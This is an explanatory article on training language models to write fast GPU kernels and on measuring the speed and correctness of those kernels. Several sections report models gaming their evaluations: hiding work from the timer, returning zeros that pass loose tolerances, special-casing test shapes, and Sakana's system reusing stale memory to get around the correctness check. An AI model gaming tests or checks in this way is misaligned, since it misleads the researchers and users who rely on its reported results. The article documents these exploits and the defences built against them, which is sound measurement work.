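Newer and less common chips have even less public code. On AMD's GPUs, a model's early attempts often don't compile, or they break the rules for connecting a kernel to PyTorch, according to *AMDKernelVault* (2026). The model's training therefore begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which it imitates working kernels. For Huawei's Ascend chips, *Compaction-Aware Reinforcement Learning For Ascend Triton Kernel Generation* (2026) gives the model a library of hardware constraints, documentation and example kernels to consult before writing.

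### Speed as a reward

Reinforcement learning doesn't need examples of good kernels, only a way to score attempts. Baronio and colleagues use this reward:

S = correct × (0.3 + baseline time ÷ kernel time)

Here "correct" is 1 if the kernel's outputs match PyTorch's on random inputs, and 0 otherwise. Suppose PyTorch takes 2 milliseconds.

| Kernel | Correct | Speedup | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails to compile | 0 | none | 0 |
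| Correct, takes 4 ms | 1 | 0.5× | 0.8 |
| Correct, takes 1 ms | 1 | 2× | 2.3 |

The training algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), compares attempts at the same task. It subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If these three kernels were the whole group, the mean would be 1.03 and the standard deviation 0.95, giving scores of −1.08, −0.24 and +1.33. The update would make the third kernel more likely and the other two less likely, even though the second is correct.

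If every attempt fails, all the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the task. The starting model must therefore already be able to write some correct kernels. Partial credit for compiling is one way to avoid this requirement, but when Baronio and colleagues tried it, their model wrote kernels that compiled but gave wrong answers. *AMDKernelVault* rewards compiling because correct kernels are so rare early on that correctness alone provides too little signal.

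### Kevin-32B and CUDA-L1

Researchers built Kevin-32B by training QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, on 180 KernelBench tasks. In the first version, the model had one attempt at each kernel, and its reward stopped rising after about 50 steps. Many kernels needed only a small syntax fix but still scored zero. The researchers then gave the model four successive attempts, with test results after each, and ran 16 such sequences per task.

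An early attempt can be worth rewarding even if it fails, because it may lead to a good kernel later. Kevin's training therefore adds discounted future rewards to each attempt's own:

Rₜ = Sₜ + 0.4 · Sₜ₊₁ + 0.4² · Sₜ₊₂ + …

If the three kernels in the table were successive attempts, the first would earn 0 + 0.32 + 0.37 = 0.69, the second 0.8 + 0.92 = 1.72, and the third 2.3.

Baronio and colleagues tested the models on 100 tasks outside the training set, with 16 sequences of eight attempts per task. The speedups below are over PyTorch's default "eager" mode, which runs operations one by one. Each task's speedup is that of the fastest of its 128 kernels, or zero if the task was unsolved.

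| Model | Tasks solved | Mean speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Kevin-32B | 82% | 1.10× |
| Same base model, trained on single attempts | 82% | 0.85× |
| QwQ-32B, without this training | 56% | 0.53× |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 38% | 0.78× |

Training on sequences produced faster kernels but didn't solve more tasks. Kevin still depended on many tries, since a single sequence averaged only 0.40×. The training was also fragile. QwQ-32B always begins its reasoning with "Okay," but after about 40 steps the openings became erratic ("Okay Amigos"), and about 15 steps later the output started to turn into nonsense.

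*CUDA-L1* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) puts speed measurements in the prompt, so the model can compare kernels while it writes. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the measurements only change the weights. Each prompt contains two earlier kernels from different speed ranges, with their speedups, and the model has to explain the difference before writing a new kernel. The new kernel's score updates the weights, and the kernel joins the pool of examples. In two simpler stages before this, the model trains on working kernels, first those written by other models and then its own.

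CUDA-L1's kernels had a mean speedup of 3.12× over PyTorch on an A100, but the median was 1.42×, because a few very large gains raised the mean. One kernel ran 64 times faster because it scaled each row directly instead of multiplying by a diagonal matrix, which is mostly zeros. The mean was 1.36× after the first two training stages, and 2.41× with plain GRPO as the third. However, Dai, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *CUDA Agent* that Li and colleagues trained and tested on the same KernelBench tasks. The results therefore show how far the method can optimise kernels for tasks it was trained on, but are weak evidence of how well it would do on new ones.

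### CUDA Agent

Dai and colleagues, at ByteDance and Tsinghua University, built their own training tasks. They collected operations from PyTorch and from Transformers, a popular model library, and had a language model chain up to five PyTorch operations into one task. Such a chain is a new problem because the best fused kernel may need a different data layout from the best kernel for each operation.

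A filter kept only tasks that ran in both eager mode and torch.compile, gave repeatable results, produced different outputs for different inputs, and took between 1 and 100 milliseconds. It also removed near copies of KernelBench tasks. This left 6,000 tasks, and about 84 percent of them combine exactly two operations.

The model, ByteDance's Seed1.6, works as a coding agent that can run shell commands and edit files. Its instructions are to profile the PyTorch program, write CUDA kernels for the slow parts, compile and test them, and continue until the result is at least 5 percent faster than torch.compile. A separate pool of 128 GPUs runs the tests and timings, so that jobs do not affect one another's measurements. The agent can take up to 150 turns per task in training and 200 in evaluation.

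The reward has four levels:

- −1 if the kernel is wrong
- 1 if it is correct but not clearly faster than eager PyTorch
- 2 if it is more than 5 percent faster than eager PyTorch only
- 3 if it is more than 5 percent faster than both eager PyTorch and torch.compile

A kernel that fails to compile gets a reward of −1, and a correct but slow one gets 1. A kernel twice as fast as both baselines gets 3, as does one 20 times as fast. Dai and colleagues chose stepped rewards because some tasks allow much larger speedups than others, so a raw speedup ratio favours easy tasks and timing errors. When they trained with the raw ratio instead, the agent beat torch.compile on 60.4 percent of tasks, down from 96.8 percent, and its geometric mean speedup fell from 2.11× to 1.25×.

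The first training run collapsed after 17 steps, which Dai and colleagues attribute to the shortage of CUDA code. The model assigned tiny probabilities to many CUDA tokens, so small rounding differences between the software that generated text and the software that updated the weights became huge relative errors. To fix this, they had the model practise on single attempts and then imitate its own successful agent sessions before the main run. They also pretrained the critic, a second network that predicts the final reward from an unfinished session. Training then ran stably for 150 steps.

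The paper's abstract says that CUDA Agent beat torch.compile on 100, 100 and 92 percent of tasks at KernelBench's three levels. Its results table gives slightly lower figures for levels 1 and 3:

| KernelBench level | CUDA Agent, tasks faster | CUDA Agent, speedup | Claude Opus 4.5, tasks faster | Claude Opus 4.5, speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: single operations | 97% | 1.87× | 72% | 1.54× |
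| 2: short sequences | 100% | 2.80× | 69% | 1.60× |
| 3: whole models | 90% | 1.52× | 50% | 1.10× |

Both models worked in the same agent loop. The speedups are geometric means over correct kernels only, using the best kernel from each session. Before training, Seed1.6 averaged 0.69× overall, so the training made a large difference. Some of the speed comes from existing libraries, because the agent could call cuBLAS for matrix multiplication and had to use cuDNN for convolutions. Its instructions also listed TF32 among the possible optimisations, so part of the gain may come from lower precision where the baseline uses full FP32.

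### Making more training data

CUDA Agent's tasks come without solutions. In *Kernel-Smith*, Du, Ge and colleagues (2026) also produce the intermediate steps towards a solution, which public repositories lack. They extracted 59,000 PyTorch modules from GitHub and had a strong model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, improve kernels for them by evolutionary search. They then split each search into single revisions and kept only the correct ones. They kept optimisation steps only if the resulting kernel also ran faster than PyTorch. This yielded more than 200,000 fine-tuning examples.

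In the reinforcement learning that followed, the model received an existing kernel and earned a reward equal to the speedup it achieved over that kernel. The choice of revisions to train on mattered a lot, and the steps with the largest gains worked best. When training included every step of a search, the model could memorise better kernels from the prompts for later steps, so the reward rose but the model learned little. First steps were too easy because they mostly involved translating PyTorch into Triton.

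Ke, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *KernelZero*, generate tasks that match the model's current ability. One model, the Proposer, receives a list of PyTorch functions and writes a program that uses them. A second, the Coder, tries to turn the program into a kernel. If the Coder succeeds on a fraction *p* of its attempts, the Proposer earns

1 − 2 · |p − 0.5|

The Proposer earns 0.8 for a task that the Coder solves in two or three of five attempts, and 0 for one it solves every time or never. The Proposer therefore has to write harder tasks as the Coder improves. The Coder earns 1 for a correct kernel, plus up to 0.1 for speed if at least half of the group's kernels are correct.

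Both models have only 7 billion parameters, and reinforcement learning took about 30 hours on at most 12 A100s. On its first attempt, the Coder wrote correct CUDA for 75.8 percent of level 1 tasks and 69.6 percent of level 2 tasks. Most of this skill came from imitating kernels written by a larger model, gpt-oss-120B, which had already raised the level 1 figure from 6.5 to 70.6 percent. Updating the Proposer throughout, instead of freezing it partway, added 0.9 percentage points on level 1 and 5.2 on level 2.

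Only 17.6 percent of first attempts in CUDA on level 1 and 2.4 percent on level 2 were both correct and faster than PyTorch. Ke and colleagues attribute this to their ban on vendor libraries, which left the Coder's kernels competing with cuBLAS and cuDNN. In Triton, where the compiler handles more of the work, the figures were 43.9 and 65.4 percent.

### Why speed rewards invite cheating

Training reinforces whatever raises the measured score, and tricking the timer can be easier than finding a faster algorithm. On a hard task, a cheat may be the only attempt that scores above zero, and GRPO then reinforces it strongly. In an early version of CUDA-L1, 82 of the 250 kernels moved work to queues that the timer did not monitor, which produced a false overall speedup of 18×.

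The teams responded partly with stricter tests. Li and colleagues made the timer wait for every queue to finish and checked kernels on 1,000 random inputs. Dai and colleagues used only five inputs, but locked the test scripts, blocked PyTorch's ready-made functions and gave the agent no web access. In *Dr. Kernel*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) recorded which Triton kernels ran, because models sometimes write a kernel and never call it.

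Researchers also limit the reward for suspiciously fast kernels. Liu and colleagues count speedups only up to 3× in their reward, and the Ascend project stops increasing the reward once a kernel reaches a target speed. Li and colleagues limit rewards to 1.5 standard deviations from the mean. When a score jumps, they also have a second model inspect the code, with the three most similar known cheats for reference.

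A kernel can also pass all these checks and be nearly useless. Liu and colleagues call this "lazy optimization": the model rewrites a trivial operation, such as a sum, and leaves the slow ones to PyTorch. During their training, the share of kernels that at least matched PyTorch's speed kept rising, but the share that were at least 1.2 times as fast levelled off after about 100 training steps. They therefore added a profiling-based reward for addressing bottlenecks. Baronio and colleagues saw the same behaviour in Kevin and gave zero reward to any answer that used PyTorch's built-in operations.

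### Have specialised models kept their lead?

Kevin no longer leads. When Ke and colleagues tested it on KernelBench, it wrote correct CUDA on the first attempt for 42.8 percent of level 1 tasks and 19.0 percent of level 2 tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a general model, scored 76.4 and 66.5 percent. A single attempt understates Kevin's ability because it was designed to revise its work repeatedly, but it had also trained on 180 of the 200 tasks.

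Later specialised models did better against the general models of their time. Dr. Kernel, with 14 billion parameters, made 31.6 percent of its level 2 kernels at least 1.2 times as fast as PyTorch, slightly more than GPT-5's 28.6 percent. In the same 40-round search, Kernel-Smith had a higher mean speedup than Claude Opus 4.6 (3.70× against 3.33×) but beat PyTorch on fewer tasks (70 percent against 77 percent). On whole models, its mean speedup was only about half as high. CUDA Agent had the clearest lead, but it was over Claude Opus 4.5, which is now several generations old.

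*KernelBench-Verified* (2026) used stricter tests and a TF32 baseline, which lowered GPT-5.5's overall speedup from 1.43× to 0.88×. As the technology publication Diario TI notes, each model had five independent tries and no feedback from compilers or profilers, so the result is little evidence of how well general models perform as agents that can revise their work.

General models gain a great deal from such feedback, and Yu and colleagues suggest that general coding agents with a good harness may make specialised agents unnecessary. The most recent evidence is consistent with this. *CompoundingKernel* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Amazon that led three public leaderboards of SOL-ExecBench in November 2026. The system improves by storing every correct kernel in an archive outside the model, and the rate of reliable measurements limited its progress.

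Specialised training can still be worthwhile when a small, cheap model is useful or a chip is unfamiliar. *How to Train Your Little Dragon* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write optimisation scripts for a compiler, and it outperformed six frontier models on tasks held out from training. A 30-billion-parameter version of Kernel-Smith produced faster kernels than much larger general models on chips from the Chinese company MetaX.

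## What a reported speedup measures

A speedup is the baseline's running time divided by the new kernel's, so one kernel can have several speedups. Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *LARK*, describe a system that proves AI-written kernels correct, and they also timed 17 of those kernels on an H100. By geometric mean, the kernels were 5.5 times as fast as eager PyTorch and 2.6 times as fast as torch.compile. For 14 of the operations a tuned library also had a kernel, and against the fastest of these the figure was 1.46×. For RMSNorm, a common normalisation step, the baseline even decides whether the new kernel is an improvement:

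| Baseline | Baseline time (µs) | Speedup of the new kernel (4.38 µs) |
|---|---|---|
| Eager PyTorch | 26.8 | 6.12× |
| torch.compile | 7.6 | 1.73× |
| FlashInfer library | 3.3 | 0.75× |

Speedup also depends on input size. A kernel for ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, ran 3.5 times as fast as eager PyTorch but slightly slower than torch.compile. The whole operation took 2 microseconds, so most of the gain over eager mode probably came from lower fixed overhead, which would make little difference on a large tensor.

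A company that serves models would usually be replacing something better than eager PyTorch, so *FastKernels* (2026) uses the kernels that ship with leading inference frameworks as its baseline. But most published speedups come from KernelBench or its descendants, which use PyTorch as the baseline.

### KernelBench and fast_p

Researchers at Stanford and Princeton released *KernelBench* in February 2025. It has 250 tasks in three levels: 100 single operations, 100 short sequences of operations that a kernel can fuse, and 50 whole architectures, such as the image classifier AlexNet. Each task fixes the input shapes. The benchmark compares the outputs of the original program and the AI model's replacement on five random inputs, then times both.

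The benchmark's main metric combines correctness and speed:

fast_p = (number of tasks with a correct kernel and a speedup above p) ÷ (number of tasks)

Suppose a model attempts ten tasks and writes correct kernels for eight. Three of those kernels run faster than PyTorch, and one of the three runs more than twice as fast. The model's fast₀ is 80 percent, its fast₁ 30 percent and its fast₂ 10 percent. Failures lower these scores, and one very large speedup can't distort them, but fast₁ counts a 1 percent gain the same as a fiftyfold gain.

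These were the first fast₁ scores, for single attempts on an L40S GPU with eager PyTorch as the baseline:

| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 12% | 36% | 2% |
| OpenAI o1 | 10% | 24% | 12% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10% | 7% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 4% | 5% | 0% |

R1 beat PyTorch on just under 20 percent of the 250 tasks, and o1 did so on 16 percent. R1's level 1 score rose to 38 percent against torch.compile, which is usually the tougher baseline. Compiled programs carried a fixed overhead on each run, which slowed the smallest tasks. R1's level 2 score also depended on the GPU, at 36 percent on the L40S and 47 percent on an A10G.

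### KernelBench-Verified

By 2026, kernels written by general models had reported average speedups well above 1× on the same tasks. *KernelBench-Verified*, which researchers at Meta and Stanford published in July 2026, makes two changes to test how much of this speedup came from the measurement.

The first was the baseline. KernelBench's tasks use FP32 numbers, which PyTorch by default multiplies at full precision. The researchers switched PyTorch to TF32 multiplication on the tensor cores, which takes one line of code.

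The second was the inputs. KernelBench draws most of its test values between 0 and 1, and ReLU leaves such values unchanged. GPT-5.5 wrote a ReLU kernel that checked for the exact shape of the test tensor and returned it unchanged, for a speedup of 374×. The researchers therefore also ran each kernel on the same inputs multiplied by 3, by 0.01 and by −1. Multiplying by −1 exposed the most failures. The other two exposed numerical bugs, such as a variance formula that subtracts two nearly equal numbers. They kept the shapes the same, because writing a kernel for one particular shape is a legitimate optimisation.

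Seven models made five independent attempts at each task, with no feedback, and the researchers counted the fastest correct kernel on an H200. They left out three level 2 tasks whose correct output is always zero.

| Model | Speedup (geometric mean) | Correct | Faster than PyTorch | Less memory than PyTorch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.88× | 98% | 53% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.80× | 91% | 51% | 58% |
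| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.61× | 90% | 40% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.60× | 88% | 42% | 55% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.57× | 94% | 41% | 62% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.48× | 97% | 43% | 64% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.47× | 94% | 41% | 62% |

GPT-5.5 scored 1.43× under the original protocol. After the changes, its kernels were still faster than PyTorch on 53 percent of tasks, so its median kernel was slightly faster than the baseline. The average is below 1× because the slow kernels fell further below the baseline than the fast ones rose above it.

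The new TF32 baseline lowered GPT-5.5's speedup more than the hidden inputs did. On level 2, TF32 alone lowered it from 1.67× to 0.88×, and the hidden inputs lowered it further to 0.85×. On level 1, the hidden inputs lowered it from 1.37× to 1.17×, and TF32 then lowered it to 0.90×. The difference between levels is consistent with how each change works, since TF32 speeds up only matrix multiplications and convolutions, while shortcuts are easiest in simple operations like ReLU. The hidden inputs alone exposed shortcuts by at least one model on 29 tasks, 26 of them on level 1. TF32 alone cut at least one model's speedup by half or more on 53 tasks.

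The 0.88× figure may be too low, however. The researchers replaced PyTorch's running time with a new one but left the models' code unchanged. A kernel that uses cuBLAS for its matrix multiplication could then run it in full FP32 while PyTorch runs it in TF32, and the researchers list the penalty on such kernels as a limitation. One level 2 task shows how large the effect might be. PyTorch spent about 0.8 milliseconds on a matrix multiplication and 0.15 on the four operations after it. GPT-5.5 left the multiplication to cuBLAS and fused the rest, but reached only 0.21× PyTorch's speed, which implies about 4.5 milliseconds. Running the multiplication in full FP32 could explain the slowdown. The researchers' explanation, that fusion had little time to save, would account for a speedup close to 1× but hardly for a program almost five times slower.

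A second experiment avoids the problem by using bf16, for which PyTorch uses the tensor cores by default. GPT-5.5 scored 0.90× on level 1, 1.63× on level 2 and 1.12× on level 3. Its kernel for the task above went from 0.21× to 1.70×. Fewer of its kernels were correct, 85 percent on level 2 compared with 99 percent before. The baseline was still eager PyTorch, so some of the level 2 gain would probably disappear against torch.compile.

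The researchers also measured each program's peak memory. GPT-5.5's kernels used less than PyTorch on 82 percent of level 1 tasks but only 36 percent of level 3 tasks, and 28 percent of its correct kernels used more. Fusion saves memory because intermediate results no longer have to be stored there, but models also waste memory on optimisations that don't work. For one small network, Gemini 3 Flash stored transposed copies of the weights so that cuBLAS could skip a step that takes almost no time. The program used 1.81 times as much memory and ran at 0.26 times the speed. Even a faster kernel can be a bad choice if its extra memory use forces a serving system to use smaller batches.

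### What changes with feedback

Feedback makes a large difference, so results obtained without it don't refute those reported for the search systems. In the original *KernelBench* experiments, ten rounds of feedback with error messages, test results and profiles raised R1's fast₁ from 12 to 43 percent on level 1, from 36 to 72 percent on level 2 and from 2 to 18 percent on level 3.

Dai and colleagues made a similar comparison for CUDA Agent. A version of the model trained to answer in a single turn averaged 0.69× the speed of torch.compile and beat it on 14 percent of tasks, while the full agent averaged 2.11× and beat it on 97 percent. The baseline was the same for both, so it cannot explain the gap, but the full agent also had more training.

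CUDA Agent's 2.11× and GPT-5.5's 0.88× can't be compared directly. CUDA Agent's figure is relative to torch.compile, for kernels that had passed a test on five random inputs. GPT-5.5's is relative to eager PyTorch with TF32, and its kernels were tested on hidden inputs. Nobody has published CUDA Agent's score under this stricter protocol.

### Averaging speedups

Suppose a model writes kernels for three tasks, with speedups of 0.5×, 0.5× and 10×.

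| Summary | Result |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 3.67× |
| Geometric mean | 1.36× |
| Median | 0.5× |
| fast₁ | 33% |
| Speedup in total time, if the tasks were equally long | 0.73× |

If each task used to take one second, they now take 2, 2 and 0.1 seconds. The total has gone from 3 seconds to 4.1, which is 37 percent longer, although both means suggest an improvement. For a real workload, the relevant formula is

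overall speedup = 1 ÷ (w₁/s₁ + w₂/s₂ + …)

where each *s* is a speedup and each *w* is that task's share of the original running time. If the third task took 90 percent of the time and the others 5 percent each, the same kernels would make the workload 3.4 times as fast. The geometric mean is 1.36× in both cases. A sensible user would also keep the old code wherever the new kernel is slower. With equally long tasks, that gives 3 ÷ 2.1, or 1.43×.

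One advantage of the geometric mean is that a doubling and a halving cancel out. Another is that the choice of baseline cannot change which of two systems ranks higher when both solve the same tasks. But the geometric mean only reduces the effect of extreme values. GPT-5.5 recorded speedups of 71×, 34× and 235× on the three always-zero tasks that *KernelBench-Verified* excludes, and including them would raise its level 2 geometric mean from 0.85× to about 0.98×.

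The average speedup can also change even if the kernels stay the same. Most papers average over correct kernels only, so the definition of "correct" determines which kernels count. Tightening the error tolerance from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁴ raised GPT-5.5's level 1 speedup from 0.90× to 1.25×. The stricter test excluded kernels that add up long rows of numbers, where rounding errors accumulate, and the average rose because those kernels were mostly slow.

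*KernelBenchX* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite effect in GEAK, an agent system that revises Triton kernels. Over three rounds, the share of tasks GEAK solved rose from 18 to 31 percent, while its average speedup fell from 1.58× to 1.44×. The average fell partly because it came to include newly repaired kernels, which averaged only 1.16× in the first revision, compared with 1.58× for those that already worked.

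One remedy is to weight each kernel by its share of running time in production systems. *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (2026) does this with tasks taken from records of those systems.

### How often correct kernels are slow

An average speedup can hide how many kernels bring no gain. Wang and colleagues ran five methods on 176 Triton tasks and timed the results on six NVIDIA GPUs. Of the correct kernels, 46.6 percent were slower than eager PyTorch, and the median speedup was 1.0008×. The share that were slower than PyTorch ranged from 18 percent on the A100 to 76 percent on the L20. A typical kernel's speedup was about twice as high on its best GPU as on its worst, and in the most extreme case it was 21 times as high.

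The best method solved only 31 percent of the tasks, which is weak by current standards. More recent results look better, though correct kernels are still not always fast. In *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (Agarwal, Garg and Singhal, 2026), a frontier model wrote correct kernels for 91 percent of 56 level 1 tasks. Only 22 had a speedup that held up when the researchers checked it independently, with a median of 1.235×.

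A speedup near 1× can also mean that the model has written very little. *Correct First, Fast Second* (2026) reports geometric mean speedups of 0.97× to 0.99× for the correct kernels written by a 7-billion-parameter model. On large matrix multiplications, the model's correct programs matched PyTorch only because they called PyTorch's own multiplication.

A correctness test places no limit on how slow a kernel may be. In *Correct but Slow*, Li, Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026) examined 22 kernels in Triton and TileLang, two languages that kernel-writing systems often target. One TileLang kernel for layer normalisation passed KernelBench's correctness check while running more than 300 times slower than PyTorch. The slow normalisation and reduction kernels mostly had faults that a programmer could repair, such as adding numbers one after another instead of in parallel. Convolutions and large matrix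 multiplications remained slow even after optimisation because of limits in the compilers and auto-tuners. Comparing each kernel's speed with both the library version and the roofline identified every slow kernel in the set.

### Distance from the hardware limit

The roofline offers a target that doesn't move when someone improves PyTorch. Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, build NVIDIA's benchmark on this idea (SOL stands for "speed of light"). A program called SOLAR traces each task's PyTorch code and uses the roofline model to calculate the limit T_SOL, the shortest possible running time on a B200 with everything fused. With T_b as the baseline's time and T_k as the new kernel's, the score is

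S = (T_b − T_SOL) ÷ ((T_k − T_SOL) + (T_b − T_SOL))

If the limit is 50 microseconds and the baseline takes 100, a kernel scores 1 if it takes 50 microseconds, 0.67 if it takes 75, 0.5 if it takes 100, and 0.25 if it takes 200.

Lin and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.10, on logarithmic scales) between a kernel's speedup over PyTorch and its distance from the hardware's speed limit. When the PyTorch version was very slow, a kernel could be ten times as fast and still take more than ten times the minimum time the hardware allowed.

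The score still depends on the baseline. For example, a kernel that takes 100 microseconds when the limit is 10 scores 0.92 if the baseline takes 1,000 microseconds, but 0.55 if the baseline takes 120. The plain ratio T_k ÷ T_SOL would be 10 in both cases.

Two medians reported on the benchmark can't be compared directly because they use different baselines. NVIDIA's own agents had a median score of 0.732 against the original PyTorch code, which means they typically closed about 63 percent of the gap to the limit. Cursor's later median of 0.56 was measured against code that an agent had already optimised. It corresponds to closing about 21 percent of a smaller gap, which was a harder task.

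SOLAR estimates the limit from the shapes of the tensors and not their values, so a kernel that exploits repeated data or an algebraic shortcut can legitimately beat it. Lin and colleagues treat any such result as a reason to check both the limit and the kernel. The limit can also be unreachable, because power and heat can keep a chip from ever reaching its peak.

The timing procedure also affects the result. Lin and colleagues lock the GPU's clock at 1,500 MHz and clear the L2 cache before every timed run. If the cache weren't cleared, a small input could stay in it from one run to the next, and a memory-bound kernel would seem faster than it is when it reads from main memory.

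### What a speedup claim has to state

A reader can interpret a reported speedup only if it comes with:

- the code it replaces, including the version, the compilation mode and whether TF32 was on
- the GPU, the number format, the input shapes and the range of values in the correctness tests
- how many attempts the model had, and what feedback it received between them
- the type of average, and how it treats failed tasks and kernels slower than the baseline
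- the timing method, including the state of the cache and any launch overhead
- the kernel's distance from the hardware limit, if the claim is that little room for improvement remains
- each kernel's share of the running time, if the claim is about a whole workload

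## How a generated kernel is shown to be correct

A speedup is worth reporting only if the new kernel computes the same function as the old one. This can be hard to check because two correct kernels rarely return exactly the same numbers.

### Rounding and tolerance

A GPU rounds the result of nearly every floating-point operation, so the order of operations matters. In FP32, neighbouring numbers near 10⁸ are 8 apart, so (10⁸ + 1) − 10⁸ gives 0, while (10⁸ − 10⁸) + 1 gives 1. The order in which a matrix kernel adds its products depends on how it divides the work into tiles, so the results of two valid kernels usually differ in their last digits.

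Tests therefore check whether outputs are close. PyTorch's function for this, torch.allclose, accepts an output *k* against a reference output *r* if every element satisfies

|k − r| ≤ atol + rtol · |r|

The absolute tolerance, atol, allows a fixed amount of error, and the relative tolerance, rtol, allows an amount that grows with the size of the correct answer. KernelBench sets both to 10⁻⁴ for FP32 and 10⁻² for 16-bit formats, and tests each kernel on a few random inputs of a single shape.

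*The Next Frontier for AI-Generated Kernels* (Martínez and Sorensen, 2026) shows that this test can reject correct kernels. A textbook matrix multiplication, which adds its products from left to right, failed one KernelBench task with an error of 53.5. Each output in that task is a sum of 1,048,576 products. If the inputs lie between 0 and 1, as most of KernelBench's do, the correct value is about 262,000 (the paper incorrectly describes it as "of order one"), and the test allows an error of about 26. Left-to-right addition is inaccurate here because it adds each small product to an already large total, and rounding discards some of the product's digits. Kahan summation, which keeps those digits in a second variable, cut the error to about 0.03.

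Five generated Triton kernels failed because of rounding, not a mistake in the algorithm. Triton multiplies FP32 numbers in the less precise TF32 format by default, and the kernels passed once Martínez and Sorensen switched them to full precision. They also passed at a tolerance of 10⁻³, so the result depended on how much rounding error the test allowed.

### How zeros can pass

The absolute tolerance causes the opposite problem. If the correct outputs are much smaller than atol, a kernel can return zeros and pass.

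A kernel that returns only zeros passes KernelBench's correctness check for softmax. The task has 4,096 rows of 393,216 numbers. Each row of the output sums to 1, so a typical element is about 0.0000025, roughly 1/4,000 of the 16-bit tolerance of 0.01. Martínez and Sorensen prove that zeros also pass in FP32 for every input the task can generate. The inputs lie between 0 and 1, so their exponentials lie between 1 and *e*. A row's exponentials therefore add up to at least 393,216, and no output can exceed *e*/393,216, about 7 × 10⁻⁶, which is within the FP32 tolerance.

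Agarwal and colleagues found two kernels in their own results that had passed this way. One applied softmax to chunks of 1,024 numbers instead of whole rows. Its outputs were hundreds of times too large, with rows summing to 384 instead of 1, but they were still below the tolerance. It scored 1.741×, and for two days the researchers treated it as their best result. The other wrote only 0.3 percent of its output and scored 283×. The researchers investigated it because no kernel could speed up a memory-bound operation that much. The benchmark's cheating detector looks for library calls, which neither kernel made. Nobody had trained the model to exploit the test. An output of all zeros passes on four of the 60 tasks the researchers examined when the test uses bf16, and on two when it uses FP32.

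Ordinary bugs also get through. Martínez and Sorensen deliberately broke softmax kernels in several ways, and KernelBench accepted one that skipped half of the output positions and another that stored every value one position too far to the right. It also accepted a kernel without a barrier to make threads wait for one another, which creates a race, meaning that the result depends on the order in which the threads run. NVIDIA's race detector caught this bug, but it checks only shared memory and also reported races, possibly false alarms, in NVIDIA's own matrix kernels.

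Researchers had known about tiny outputs for some time. The evaluation group METR removed 45 of the 250 tasks for its study *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025), including those whose outputs all lay between −0.01 and 0.01. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes a later release that repaired many tasks and enlarged the inputs so that launch overhead would no longer dominate the timings. Larger inputs don't help with softmax, however, because its outputs get smaller as rows get longer. All the failures that Martínez and Sorensen found were in this repaired version.

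### Sakana's AI CUDA Engineer

The best-known failure of a kernel test came in February 2025, when the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that translated PyTorch programs into CUDA and improved them by evolutionary search. Sakana claimed that its kernels ran common operations 10 to 100 times as fast as PyTorch, and released more than 17,000 kernels that it described as verified. The accompanying paper, *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025), reported much lower median speedups of 1.52× on the 186 tasks where the system at least matched PyTorch, and 1.34× on all 250.

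Outsiders soon tried to reproduce the largest speedups and could not. According to the newsletter Import AI (2025), a Twitter user who examined some of the kernels found that the system had exploited a memory flaw in the evaluation code to avoid the correctness check. By 24 February, four days after the date on the paper, Sakana had confirmed the flaw and apologised. In its statement, which Gareth Halfacree (2025) quotes in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, Sakana also said that the system could find other exploits in the benchmark's tasks. Sakana had already discarded some early results in which the system reused the output of a previous PyTorch run.

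A kernel can pass a correctness test without doing any arithmetic if its output memory already holds the answer. The harness first computes the correct answer with PyTorch, then releases the memory that held it. When the new kernel requests memory for its own output, it may receive the same block with the answer still there, and it then passes even if it does nothing. In a study published six days before Sakana's paper, METR removed one suspiciously fast result that it attributed to this effect. Kevin's developers closed the loophole by running the new kernel before the reference.

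Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*, a summary of a Nikkei Asia report, gives Ha's preliminary estimate of the real gain as closer to 10 to 100 percent. The original median gain of 1.52×, or 52 percent, was within that range. The flaw had most inflated the extreme results, which were the ones Sakana advertised.

In September 2025, Sakana's researchers published a stricter benchmark, robust-kbench, in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025). They first ran a new version of their system on 200 KernelBench tasks. The average speedup was 3.13×, but it fell to 1.49× when they excluded tasks with exploitable flaws. Robust-kbench tests each kernel with several input settings and sets of starting weights. It also covers the backward pass, where the system's gains were smaller than in the forward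 pass.

The new system also uses language models to check for errors before a kernel runs on a GPU. After the researchers tuned the prompts, the checkers were right about 82 percent of the time on compilation errors, 80 percent on memory errors and 73 percent on numerical errors. Each test set had only 30 kernels, half of them with the error, so guessing would score 50 percent. The checkers are accurate enough to save GPU time by discarding bad candidates early, but they are wrong too often to certify that a kernel is correct.

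### Shapes the developer never tried

Even with a sensible tolerance, a test at one input shape can miss a bug that appears only at others. *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (Sarkar, 2026) tested 24 small kernels, 15 correct and nine with planted bugs. All nine buggy kernels passed a test at one fixed shape. Sarkar then used fuzzing, running each kernel on many automatically generated inputs. The fuzzer varied the shapes, including awkward ones such as rows of three numbers, and compared each output with a 64-bit reference. It caught all nine buggy kernels and passed all 15 correct ones. Sarkar also ran an expanded set of 26 kernels on five types of GPU, and the verdicts were the same on each.

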